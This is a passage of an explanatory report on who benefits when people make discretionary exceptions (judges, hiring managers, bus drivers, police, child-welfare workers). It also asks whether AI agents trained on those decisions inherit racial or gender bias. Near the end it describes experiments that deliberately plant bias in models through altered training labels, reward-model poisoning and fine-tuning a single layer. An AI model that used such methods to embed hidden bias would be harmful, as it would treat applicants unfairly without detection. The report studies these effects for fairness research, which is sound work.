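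If judges depart from sentencing guidelines in ways that favor white defendants, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences should have grown after the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2010 that the gap in otherwise similar cases had grown from 5.5% to 23.3%, and later revised the second figure to 19.5%. *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found a much smaller increase of two months, or about 4% of the average sentence. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi 2013) found no increase and perhaps a slight fall.

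These studies reach different results partly because they define similar defendants differently. The Commission compared people with the same recommended sentence, but that recommendation depends on the charges prosecutors choose. Suppose police arrest two men for selling the same amount of a drug. The prosecutor charges the Black man with an offence that carries a mandatory minimum of 60 months, and the white man with one for which the guidelines recommend 40. If the judge gives each man the recommended sentence, the Commission's method finds no gap. Starr and Rehavi compared people arrested for the same offence, so their method would find a gap of 20 months.

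Their method also accounts for changes that partly cancel out. If racial disparities grew in judges' departures but shrank in charges, the Commission would report a growing gap even if the overall gap between Black and white people arrested for the same crime had not grown.

In cases from 2007 to 2009, Starr and Rehavi found that Black men received sentences about 10% longer than white men with similar arrest offences, criminal records and backgrounds. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring charges with a mandatory minimum against Black men, which explained at least half the gap. The researchers don't claim to have proved discrimination, since the cases may have differed in ways the data don't show.

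The other source of disagreement is timing. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden jump right after the ruling. A simple before-and-after comparison over several years could wrongly attribute to *Booker* the effects of changes in the mix of cases, the judges and the Justice Department's policies. Looking for a sudden jump avoids this problem, but it can't detect an effect that builds up slowly.

Yang's results suggest that *Booker* did widen racial gaps in sentencing. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, so Yang could compare judges who had similar cases. Racial gaps were larger in the sentences given by judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never had to follow binding guidelines. Yang thinks the judges appointed earlier had got used to the guidelines and kept following them. Hardly any of the new judges would have been at work in the first months after the ruling, so Starr and Rehavi's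 method would have missed them. Both findings could therefore be right if the ruling changed little at first and the gap grew as new judges arrived.

Starr and Rehavi are cautious about their result because *Booker* applied to every serious federal crime at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Ordinary monthly fluctuations could also hide a jump or be mistaken for one. Lower courts had already been confused about the guidelines before the ruling, so there was no sharp divide between the periods before and after it.

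Both studies found that prosecutors brought more mandatory minimum charges against Black defendants after *Booker*, though the increase was brief in Starr and Rehavi's data. Many legal scholars expect this kind of shift, in which limits on the discretion of either judges or prosecutors give the other more power. An agent trained only on judges' departures from the guidelines would pass on the prosecutors' unequal choices, much as a lending agent would pass on unequal help with paperwork.

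### What advice from algorithms has changed so far

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of the tools are old-fashioned statistical scores, and they found only one in use that relied on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The research therefore offers little direct evidence about how judges would treat advice from an agent built on a language model.

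In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges received a risk score in some of the 1,891 cases and not in others. They followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but they predicted who would reoffend no better with the score than without it. This held for both sexes and across racial groups.

The trial was too small to show whether judges make exceptions equally, because a gap of a few points is hard to detect, as it is in mortgage lending. A separate review of 21 studies found little evidence that risk scores affect racial groups differently, but few of the studies were high quality.

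In the trial, the score was wrong more often than judges deciding without it, and it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. This contrasts with the city where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges in the trial who overrode the score to be lenient may well have improved the outcome. Whether exceptions help defendants therefore depends on the quality of the score as well as the skill of the judge.

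Virginia law requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about bail, sentencing and parole, even when an AI tool gives a recommendation (*Va. Code Ann. § 19.2-11.14*, 2026). An agent trained on past exceptions could therefore only advise Virginia's judges, who could override its advice as freely as they have overridden the risk scores.

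## Who benefits when hiring managers and front-line staff bend the rules

Banks and courts record what a program or guideline recommended, but most everyday exceptions leave no such record. When a bus driver lets someone ride without paying, or a police officer writes down a lower speed than the driver's, nobody files a reason. To count these favours, researchers have to send people out to ask for them or look for traces in other data. Hiring is easier to study because some employers score applicants with a test and let managers overrule the result.

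### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used the same online test to fill low-skilled service jobs. They don't name the job but compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call centre work. The test covered computer skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. It rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers saw the colour but could ignore it. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from about 400,000 applicants.

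The firms mainly wanted people who would stay. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Once managers could see the test results, their new hires stayed about 25% longer.

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a higher-rated green one goes without a job. Because jobs are limited, leniency towards one applicant harms another. Hoffman and colleagues measured exceptions by counting every pair in which the lower-rated applicant got a job and the higher-rated one didn't, then dividing by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced.

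Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow makes four exceptions, by passing over four greens for the yellow. Hiring both reds would make 16, the maximum, by passing over eight better-rated applicants for each. The manager therefore makes 25% of the possible exceptions, close to the study's average of 22%. This percentage is different from the share of low scorers who get a job.

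Managers might overrule the test because they know something it doesn't measure, such as how well an applicant handled the interview. They might also be biased or wrong. The firm can't see which, but it can compare the people they hire. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did it most would know the most and hire the best people. If the managers who overrule it most hire worse people than their colleagues do, some of their exceptions must come from bias or error.

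Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people, at least by the firms' main standard, which was how long hires stayed. Among managers at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the mix of applicants. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. It lengthened job tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

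The researchers also followed applicants who were passed over by a manager but got a job in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed 14% longer than the reds, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellows, which could be chance. The managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, either. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions didn't noticeably improve it.

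The main weakness is that the researchers could see who was hired but not who was offered a job. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held among groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this error is less likely.

The study measures how long hires stayed in the job and doesn't report which racial groups or which sex gained from the exceptions. The tenure figures could look the same whether the exceptions went mostly to white applicants, mostly to minority applicants or equally to both. The study's definition of bias includes any preference that doesn't serve the firm, from racial favouritism to a liking for people with the same hobbies, and its method can't separate bias from overconfidence. Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier study by David Autor and David Scarborough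 that did examine minority hiring in retail, but it measured what happened when employers introduced a test, not who gained when managers overruled it.

An employer that trained an agent only on decisions by the managers whose hires stayed longest would still have to check whether those managers treated groups equally.

### Free rides in Brisbane

Mujcic and Frijters (2013), in *Still Not Allowed on the Bus*, directly measured who gets a small favour. Between May 2011 and June 2012, 29 testers boarded buses in Brisbane, Australia, with an empty travel card. When a tester scanned the card, the machine flashed red and made a loud noise. The tester then told the driver they had no money but needed to get to a station about two kilometres away. A ticket cost A$4.50, and the company's rules forbade drivers to let adults ride free.

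Every tester needed an exception and asked for one, so the share who rode free is the exception rate. Drivers said yes in 64% of the 1,552 boardings. Testers wore ordinary clothes in 1,281 of the 1,552, and in the rest they wore either an army uniform or a business suit with a briefcase. The last column of the table comes from a later survey, in which drivers looked at a photograph of a tester and said what they would do.

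| Testers | Rode free in ordinary clothes | Rode free in a suit | Rode free in army uniform | Drivers who said they would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| Asian | 73% | 69% | 90% | 62% |
| Indian | 51% | 83% | 93% | 76% |
| Black | 36% | 67% | 77% | 86% |

In ordinary clothes, white testers received exceptions 36 percentage points more often than Black testers, while the gap in lenient mortgage overrides was about 3 points. Black testers in suits did roughly as well as white testers in jeans. The figures for suits and uniforms are less precise because each is based on 21 to 60 boardings.

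Only five testers were Black and six were white, so one person's manner could have affected the results. Drivers let white men on 85% of the time and white women only 58% of the time, which shows how much testers of the same race could differ. To guard against this, the researchers didn't tell the testers that the study was about race, gave them a fixed sentence to say, and had assistants secretly watch some of the boardings. They also had 40 people rate photographs of the testers for attractiveness, aggressiveness and trustworthiness. After they accounted for these ratings, the driver and the conditions, the gap between white and Black testers was 44 points. The gap between white and Indian testers shrank to 8.5 points, which could be due to chance.

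The drivers gave fewer free rides when the bus was at least about half full. The researchers' adjusted estimates suggest that a crowd raised white testers' chances of a free ride and lowered everyone else's. Most of the other passengers were white, and Mujcic and Frijters suspect that drivers were responding to what those passengers would approve of.

The researchers seem to have changed their minds about the cause. In 2013 they thought drivers favoured people who seemed to belong to their own community, which would explain why the army uniform helped so much. *The Colour of a Free Ride* (Mujcic and Frijters, 2021) reports the same main figures. But according to Warwick Business School, where Mujcic works, the published study found no sign that drivers favoured their own racial group. Drivers appeared to use skin colour as a proxy for things they couldn't see, perhaps including honesty. An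 agent that could check whether a card was faulty wouldn't need to guess, but if it learned from the drivers' decisions, it could learn their guesses too.

The bus company could close the gap by making drivers refuse everyone who can't pay. Warwick Business School's *The hidden cost of discrimination* calls this heavy-handed and suggests regular audits instead. It also estimates that white passengers in Brisbane would lose as much as A$2.5 million of free travel a year if drivers treated them as they treat Black passengers. Based on the experiment's figures, a complete ban would take free rides from twice as large a share of white passengers without a fare as Black passengers, but 36 of every 100 Black passengers would also lose a ride that a driver would have given them.

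### What the drivers said they would do

A few months after the experiment, research assistants approached drivers at rest stops. They showed each driver a photograph of one tester in ordinary clothes and asked whether the driver would let that person ride with an empty card. Of the drivers shown a Black tester, 86% said yes, but drivers in the experiment had let Black testers ride only 36% of the time. The assistants had collected 108 complete answers when the company told its drivers to stop taking part.

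If the survey answers were split evenly, about 27 drivers judged each group. With so few, the 19-point lead of Black testers over white ones could be chance. The 50-point difference between what drivers said about Black testers and what drivers did is much too large to be chance. Mujcic and Frijters call this difference dishonest self-reporting, which may be unfair to some of the drivers. Those surveyed weren't necessarily the ones who had refused, and people can sincerely expect to be kinder than they are.

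This matters for anyone who trains an agent on hypothetical answers, as DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did. Suppose the bus company trained one agent on its drivers' survey answers and another on their actual decisions, and both agents could tell passengers' race. The first would, if anything, favour Black passengers, while the second would let white passengers ride twice as often as Black ones.

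The company might well prefer the first agent. If the survey answers express how drivers think they should behave, they may be better to train on than the drivers' actual behaviour. But the company couldn't claim that the agent decides as its staff do, and it couldn't use the survey to check whether its staff discriminate. The survey might also make the agent more generous than the company expects, since drivers said yes 69% of the time in the survey and 60% on the road.

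The drivers' reasons are just as hard to learn from. Among those who said they would refuse, about 91% rated their work agreement, which forbids free rides, as very important, and about 68% said it was unimportant whether they could relate to the passenger. The rule is a true reason for refusing anyone, but it can't explain why drivers applied it to only some passengers.

If the drivers in the experiment had written "It's against the rules" after every refusal, they would have written it for 64 of every 100 Black testers in ordinary clothes and 28 of every 100 white ones. A model trained on these explanations could learn both to give this respectable reason and to give it more than twice as often to Black passengers. A manager who read the explanations one at a time would miss the disparity, because each explanation would look acceptable.

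### Speeding tickets just below the higher fine

Police officers can do drivers a favour by recording a lower speed. In Florida the fine jumps at 10 miles per hour over the limit. UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing* explains that officers may choose what speed to charge and often pick one just below such a jump. At 9 mph over the limit, the fine in most Florida counties is $135. If an officer catches a driver at 15 mph over and writes a ticket for 9, the driver has received a lenient exception that isn't visible on the ticket.

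These favours show up in ticket records because they cluster at one number. According to Quartz's *New research shows racial bias*, more than 30% of the Florida Highway Patrol's speeding tickets were for exactly 9 mph over the limit. It is far more likely that officers rounded speeds down than that so many people were driving at exactly that speed. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used this clustering to measure who received leniency. Gigafact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?* reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets and 25% of minority drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over.

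Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42% of officers discriminate, so the problem isn't limited to a few officers, but most don't seem to treat minority drivers worse. Goncalves told Quartz, which covered an early draft of the study, that the gap would shrink only slightly if every officer treated minority drivers the way they treat white drivers. Regional differences also contributed to the gap, much as differences between counties did among Kentucky's judges. The published study finds that moving lenient officers to different areas could effectively reduce the gap.

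Tickets record only the speed an officer chose to write down, and they leave out drivers whom nobody stopped. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) avoids both problems by using location data from 222,838 people who drove for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Minority drivers were 24–33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23–34% more in fines. These figures reflect both the decision to stop a driver and the decision about the fine, so they don't measure the discount alone, but faster driving is unlikely to explain the gap.

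An agent trained on these tickets might learn nothing about leniency, because a ticket for 9 mph over the limit with a matching fine looks as if the officer followed the rule. The harm could come later, if an insurer or a court gave the ticket to another agent as a fact about how the person drives.

### When child-welfare workers narrowed the gap

Human discretion doesn't always widen racial gaps. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. An investigation may protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for the family. Since August 2016, a program has scored cases from 1 to 20 using records of the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. Workers can depart from the score but need a supervisor's approval to turn away the cases the program rates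 most serious.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the workers' decisions with what the program would have done alone. They assumed the county would have investigated the same number of cases, choosing those with the highest scores. They left out cases the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

| Who decides | Investigated, cases with a Black child | Investigated, other cases | Gap in percentage points |
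|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the program | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the program | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| The program alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The workers kept the gap at 9 points when the program alone would have widened it to 15. The gap was smaller because workers also used information that the score left out, probably including what the caller had just told them. They don't seem to have gone easier on Black families with high scores, since the researchers found no sign that workers treated the score differently by race.

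For a time, a technical fault made the program display the wrong score for some families, which let the researchers check how good that information was. When a displayed score was too low, workers investigated anyway, at even higher rates than for similar families with correct scores. The families they investigated were also more likely to need services or a reopened case. The fault didn't affect families at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but it suggests that many of these overrides were well informed. At any given score, however, workers were more likely to investigate a case involving a Black child.

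Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, reached a similar result after correcting their own earlier study. The county had told them about errors in their data, such as several identity numbers for the same child, and sent them a corrected set. The gap between Black and white children was now 17.9 points for the program alone and 7.1 points for workers using it, compared with 20 and 9 in the original study. Part of the difference between the program and the workers may be because the program alone would have investigated many more children, a problem that Fogliato and colleagues avoided by keeping the number of investigations the same.

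The correction reversed another finding. In the original data, the program alone was more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected data, the workers were slightly more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can change what happens to the child.

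*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate reports about 4,681 children. The teams could see an algorithm's risk score for only some families, chosen at random. Without the score, they investigated low-risk Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-risk children. With the score, they investigated both groups at similar rates, so the algorithm helped correct a disparity that people produced when deciding on their own.

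The 60 points may be a large overestimate. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Siblings shared a single decision, so a group that small might contain only about ten families. The evidence on children's safety is better. When teams had the score, children later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, even though the teams did not carry out more investigations.

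Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The score alone could have led the county to investigate Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately, and the workers guarded against that. The two studies had different results for unaided workers, but in both, people who could see a score and depart from it treated groups more equally than the score alone would have.

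The contrast with Brisbane is partly due to the rule. Drivers who follow a rule against free rides refuse everyone, which leaves no racial gap, so bending the rule unequally could only create one. The Allegheny score already had a 15-point gap that workers could reduce by overriding it. The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, while a bus driver had only a few seconds and a stranger's appearance to go on. Working in a group may also help, since the Colorado score improved equity more in larger teams.

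As with the skilled bail judges, an agent trained on the Allegheny workers' decisions could reproduce them only if its files recorded what the workers had learned from the call.

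## What models take from the human decisions they are trained on

Researchers could test directly whether a model learns favouritism from human exceptions by measuring its exception gap before and after training it on people's decisions. Nobody seems to have published such a test. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained models on human exceptions, but their scenarios didn't mention race or sex, so they couldn't measure a gap. The available evidence is indirect, and comes from tests of models not trained on exceptions and from experiments in which researchers trained models on decisions they had deliberately biased.

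Even a direct test would be easy to misread. A model that refuses every exception has an exception gap of zero. Suppose a bank trains this model on the decisions of officers who approve 60% of applicants with a score of 579, whatever their race, and the model then approves 64% of white applicants and 56% of Black ones. The model's gap has grown from zero to 8 points, although the officers' decisions had no gap. The model may have had the preference since pre-training, but its refusals hid it. To isolate the effect of the human decisions, researchers would have to train one copy of the model on decisions with a known gap and another on decisions without one, and then compare the two.

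### Hiring tests in which women and Black candidates gained

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated fictional candidates for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Each résumé had eight versions, which differed only in a short text stating whether the candidate was male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. The model read a job description and two résumés and chose one candidate. Each model made 70,800 of these choices, so the researchers could estimate how much each trait mattered after accounting for education, experience, skills and grades.

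Nine of the models were only pre-trained. The other twenty were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further on curated examples to follow instructions and conform to people's norms and preferences. The instruction-tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. The advantage for women was worth about as much as an extra year of education. Given a man and a woman with identical résumés, these models would choose the woman about 53 times out of 100.

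Wang and colleagues also compared ten instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained versions. The table shows these models alongside a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictional applications to human employers. The figures for the models are calculated from the changes Wang and colleagues report.

| Difference in how often candidates are chosen | Human employers | Models before instruction tuning | Models after instruction tuning |
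|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates compared with white | −32% | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled candidates compared with non-disabled | −41% | −3% | −8% |

The models reversed the racial gap usually seen in human decisions and penalized disability much less than people usually do. This counts against the simple view that a model trained on human writing will pick up employers' prejudices. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on employers' actual decisions, because instruction tuning doesn't normally use hiring records.

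Much of the amplification mentioned in the study's title happened because the models started responding to the résumés at all after instruction tuning. Before tuning, qualifications explained almost none of their choices. Afterwards, the models gave each qualification 235–352% more weight. The weight on being female rose by 396% and the weight on being Black by 413%, only somewhat more than the weight on qualifications. The weight on disability rose by 152%, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications than it had before.

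The results were less favourable when a résumé had no work experience, which also removed the evidence of the candidate's skills. Instruction tuning then introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. People who need exceptions are often missing something from their files, such as a test score or a long credit history, so they may not get the advantages in the table.

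Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the hiring results in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully public data. Among about 110,000 safety examples, those that argued for a group's equal standing concerned disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This fits the hiring results, but it is a correlation in one model family, and the safety examples made up only about 5% of the instruction-tuning data. If the explanation is right, a model can learn to favour a group from statements about that group in its training data, even if none of the examples is a hiring decision.

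*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found much weaker effects of race and sex. The study tested ten open models from 2025 or later, before and after post-training, using names to indicate applicants' race and sex and graduation dates to indicate their age. On average, post-training shifted the models' choices only 1.1–1.5 percentage points towards Black and female applicants, and a few unusual models accounted for much of that shift. Before post-training, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black applicants about 7 percentage points less often than white ones, and post-training almost eliminated the difference. Without those two models, the average shift on race was close to zero.

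The more consistent change was against older applicants. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose them, with an average fall of 3.6 points across all ten. In the Olmo models, Bone and colleagues traced this change to supervised fine-tuning, the method that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used to teach exceptions. Supervised fine-tuning also did the most to improve the models' choice of qualified applicants, so a company that checked only whether it had improved its agent's decisions could miss the new bias.

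The models also agreed more after the later training. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After the training, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An applicant refused by one loan officer can try another bank, but this may not help if both banks use agents with similar training.

### Mortgage tests in which Black applicants lost

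Tests on mortgages found the opposite racial pattern. In April 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real applications from 2022 (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024). They varied the credit score and stated that the applicant was either Black or white. The model recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with otherwise identical applications. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

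The gap was widest for the weakest applications, at 13.3 points for a credit score of about 654. It also grew with the applicant's debts and with the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The experiment had no cutoff for the model to override, but these applicants are the most likely to need leniency from a lender.

Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each prompt removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 percentage points to 0.14. The change is easy to make, but it worked on a model that was given each applicant's race. Nobody seems to have tested it on a model that has learned a preference from human exceptions.

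Few lenders would tell a model an applicant's race, and the approval gap was much smaller when the model wasn't told. In a later presentation of the study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 1.3 points when only names signalled race. When only the applicant's city signalled race, the gap was 0.3 points, which could be chance.

They also ran the model on 1,000 real loans. When the prompt left out race, the model recommended similar interest rates for Black and white borrowers with similar finances. When it included race, the model recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, although they had fallen behind on payments no more often than white borrowers.

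It isn't clear why models favoured Black candidates in one study and white applicants in the other. GPT-4 Turbo is older than most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, and developers may have done more since then to prevent racial discrimination. Lending may also differ from hiring, because models could associate race with credit risk in ways that don't affect how they evaluate a résumé.

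Somewhat newer models did better on mortgages. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It found no racial gap in the model's approvals or confidence, and its main findings also held for versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Because only the names differed, this result should be compared with the 1.3-point gap for names, not the 8.5-point gap for stated race, and 1,500 pairs might not reliably detect a gap as small as 1.3 points. All three are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the large commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently.

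Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the models' internal computations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The difference between the lists for Black and white applicants grew from layer to layer, even though the decisions were the same. By magnifying this difference and adding it back at a middle layer, the researchers reversed nearly all of the decisions in some tests. In Gemma, pushing white applicants' numbers towards those of Black applicants changed many decisions, while pushing the other way changed few. Qwen showed the opposite pattern.

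A bank doesn't tamper with its model's layers, so this result alone wouldn't affect applicants. But Tripathy and Buckmann also made Gemma consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer of the model, which has about 12 billion parameters in total. They were trying to create bias, and training on a bank's exceptions would do so less directly. Still, a bank that tests a model and finds it fair should test it again after any fine-tuning.

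Other work on hiring is similarly mixed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, although internal signals that affect hiring differed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a purpose-built hiring model and reports significant demographic bias in the language models' answers.

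### What hobbies and languages reveal

Models can still work out an applicant's background even when a résumé has no name on it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on such résumés from Singapore. They made 40 variants of each of 100 résumés, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, one candidate might speak Mandarin and build computers, while another might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque.

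The models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity from languages and gender mostly from activities and hobbies. When the models compared each résumé with a version without these details, the best-treated group won 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group on average. Chinese men did best overall, and Malay and Indian women tended to do worst when models scored each résumé separately.

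Some of the details could matter for the job, since a robotics club might suggest technical interest. But the ranking of the groups was similar in male- and female-dominated occupations. In a smaller test where only the stated language differed, all four models chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would probably reveal less and produce smaller gaps.

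In the mortgage tests, stating race produced a much larger gap than names did. That doesn't fit one possible explanation of the earlier results, which is that instruction tuning makes models careful when a file states someone's race but not when a hobby hints at it. An employer or bank therefore can't infer how a model will treat its applicants from a test that signalled race in another way.

### Training on deliberately biased decisions

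Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much bias a model learns from biased decisions. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as fair, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained a model to predict the altered scores from the application materials.

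To measure the model's bias, they rewrote each application to look as if it came from a man or a woman, changing names, pronouns and other clues, and compared the predicted scores. They proved that the gap should follow a simple formula:

gap the model learns = gap it learns from the original scores + 2b × s

Here 2b is the gap the researchers added, because men gain b points and women lose b. The share s is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the file, that the applicant is a man. In these applications s was about 0.91, so the model picked up about 91% of any bias the researchers added. In the earlier postcode example, where race was much harder to infer from the file, the model kept 36% of the gap.

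The measured gaps matched the formula almost perfectly. With b at 2.5, a programme that admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score would have admitted almost no women.

When trained on the original scores, the model rated the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave the model more detailed information about applicants' academic records, so the officers don't seem to have caused it. The researchers suggest that the text alone didn't capture some qualities the officers valued, that women had more of these qualities on average, and that the model used gender as a stand-in for them.

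An agent trained on exceptions would be especially likely to have this problem. Loan officers may approve an applicant with a credit score of 579 because of something they learned in conversation, such as a new contract or a supportive family. If white applicants mention such things more often and the files don't record them, the agent could learn to approve white applicants more often, even if every officer applied the same standard to everyone.

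Isley and colleagues used ridge regression, a statistical method, on numerical summaries of the text. A study found that fine-tuned language models can learn added bias too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), models recommended one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Names and pronouns showed the person's gender, and all other information stayed the same.

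The researchers took labels recording which of two recommendations was better and changed some of them to favour the stereotype. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and fine-tuned a language model on the answers it scored highest. The more labels they changed, the more often OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS recommended stereotypical jobs. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results.

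The bias also spread to a task that wasn't in the training data. After training on jobs, the models became more likely to recommend films that people of the user's gender tend to rate higher. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues similarly found that training on one scenario made models more lenient in others. If favouritism spreads along with leniency, a company that trains an agent on its staff's refund decisions could also change how the agent treats people who ask for credit.

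In both experiments, the researchers added the bias themselves. Such bias is probably easier to learn than real favouritism, which varies between decision-makers and may depend on details that aren't recorded in any file. The experiments show that training can pass on bias, but they don't show how much of a 3-point gap in mortgage exceptions an agent would learn.

### Whether reasons carry more bias than labels

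No study seems to have compared a model trained on biased labels with one trained on the same decisions plus explanations to see which learned more bias. Tan and colleagues instead prompted models to explain their hiring decisions. When the models compared two résumés, the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall change could be due to chance. Training on people's reasons might have a different effect from prompting models to explain themselves.

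Explanations could reduce the bias a model learns. In supervised fine-tuning, the model usually learns to predict every word of the answer, so when the answer includes an explanation, the yes or no is only a small part of what it learns. If the reasons mostly concern the size of the departure or whose fault it was, the model may learn to look for those things in new cases.

Explanations could also add bias. "The downturn wasn't her fault" reveals the applicant's sex, even if the bank has removed it from the file. Officers might write warm, detailed reasons for people they like and a single line about policy for everyone else. The model could then learn to associate approval with the details that make an applicant sympathetic. A bank could easily remove the pronouns, but it would have more trouble removing differences in tone or effort.

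### Whose decisions the agent learns from

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained their models on decisions from a group of people that was narrow in some ways. All of them had finished high school and had taken part in at least 25 earlier studies on the recruitment website. At least 99% of their previous work there had been approved, so they were probably better than most people at following instructions.

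If a bank pools its officers' decisions, the busiest officers count the most. In the earlier example, one officer in ten approved Black applicants 30 percentage points less often than white ones, which created a 3-point gap in the pooled decisions. If that officer handled 40% of the cases, the gap would be 12 points. The bank could prevent this by giving each officer the same total weight in the training data.

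The bank could instead train the agent only on officers who treat groups equally, but it would have trouble identifying them. With only a few dozen decisions per officer, it would mostly choose officers whose gaps between groups were small by chance. It would need about 1,100 decisions from each officer to bring the random variation in that officer's gap down to 3 points. Choosing officers for their good results might not improve the agent, since an agent that imitated the most skilled bail judges did no better than one that imitated the rest.

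### Real records or hypothetical answers

Hypothetical cases avoid some of the problems with real records. The person deciding sees exactly the same information as the model, so the model doesn't have to use race or sex as a proxy for what was said in a conversation missing from its data. The designers can also leave out every detail that reveals a person's group. A model trained on such cases can't learn a racial gap from the decisions, though it may still have one from earlier training.

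The disadvantage is that people may not do what they say they would, as the Brisbane bus drivers showed. Records of real decisions contain what staff decided when money or their jobs were at stake, but also any favouritism, including the effects of unequal help with paperwork.

A bank could combine the two approaches by asking its own loan officers to judge invented files with randomly assigned names. Because the names would be unrelated to the rest of the file, any difference in approvals between Black-sounding and white-sounding names would come from the officers or from chance. If the bank then deleted the names before training, the model would learn the officers' average decision for each kind of file, with no clues to whom they had favoured. However, the officers would know that no real loan was at stake and might guess that the bank was testing them for bias.

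### Removing clues or listing what counts

A bank that deletes names and pronouns from its training records may still end up with a biased model. After Isley and colleagues replaced the obvious signs of gender in the master's applications with neutral wording, a model could identify the man in a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Models trained on the redacted applications still learned some of the added bias. They would pass a test that changed only names and pronouns, because the redaction removes those details.

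The researchers also tried averaging the model's predictions for the male and female versions of each application, which guarantees that changing the gender clues doesn't change the result. But the model had used gender to make up for missing information, so removing its apparent preference for women penalised qualified women. The programme would have admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than with the researchers' preferred method.

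That method listed what should count instead of trying to remove what shouldn't. The researchers and admissions staff drew up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored each application on these measures, and the final model received only the scores. It learned almost none of the added bias and selected a stronger class than any other method tested.

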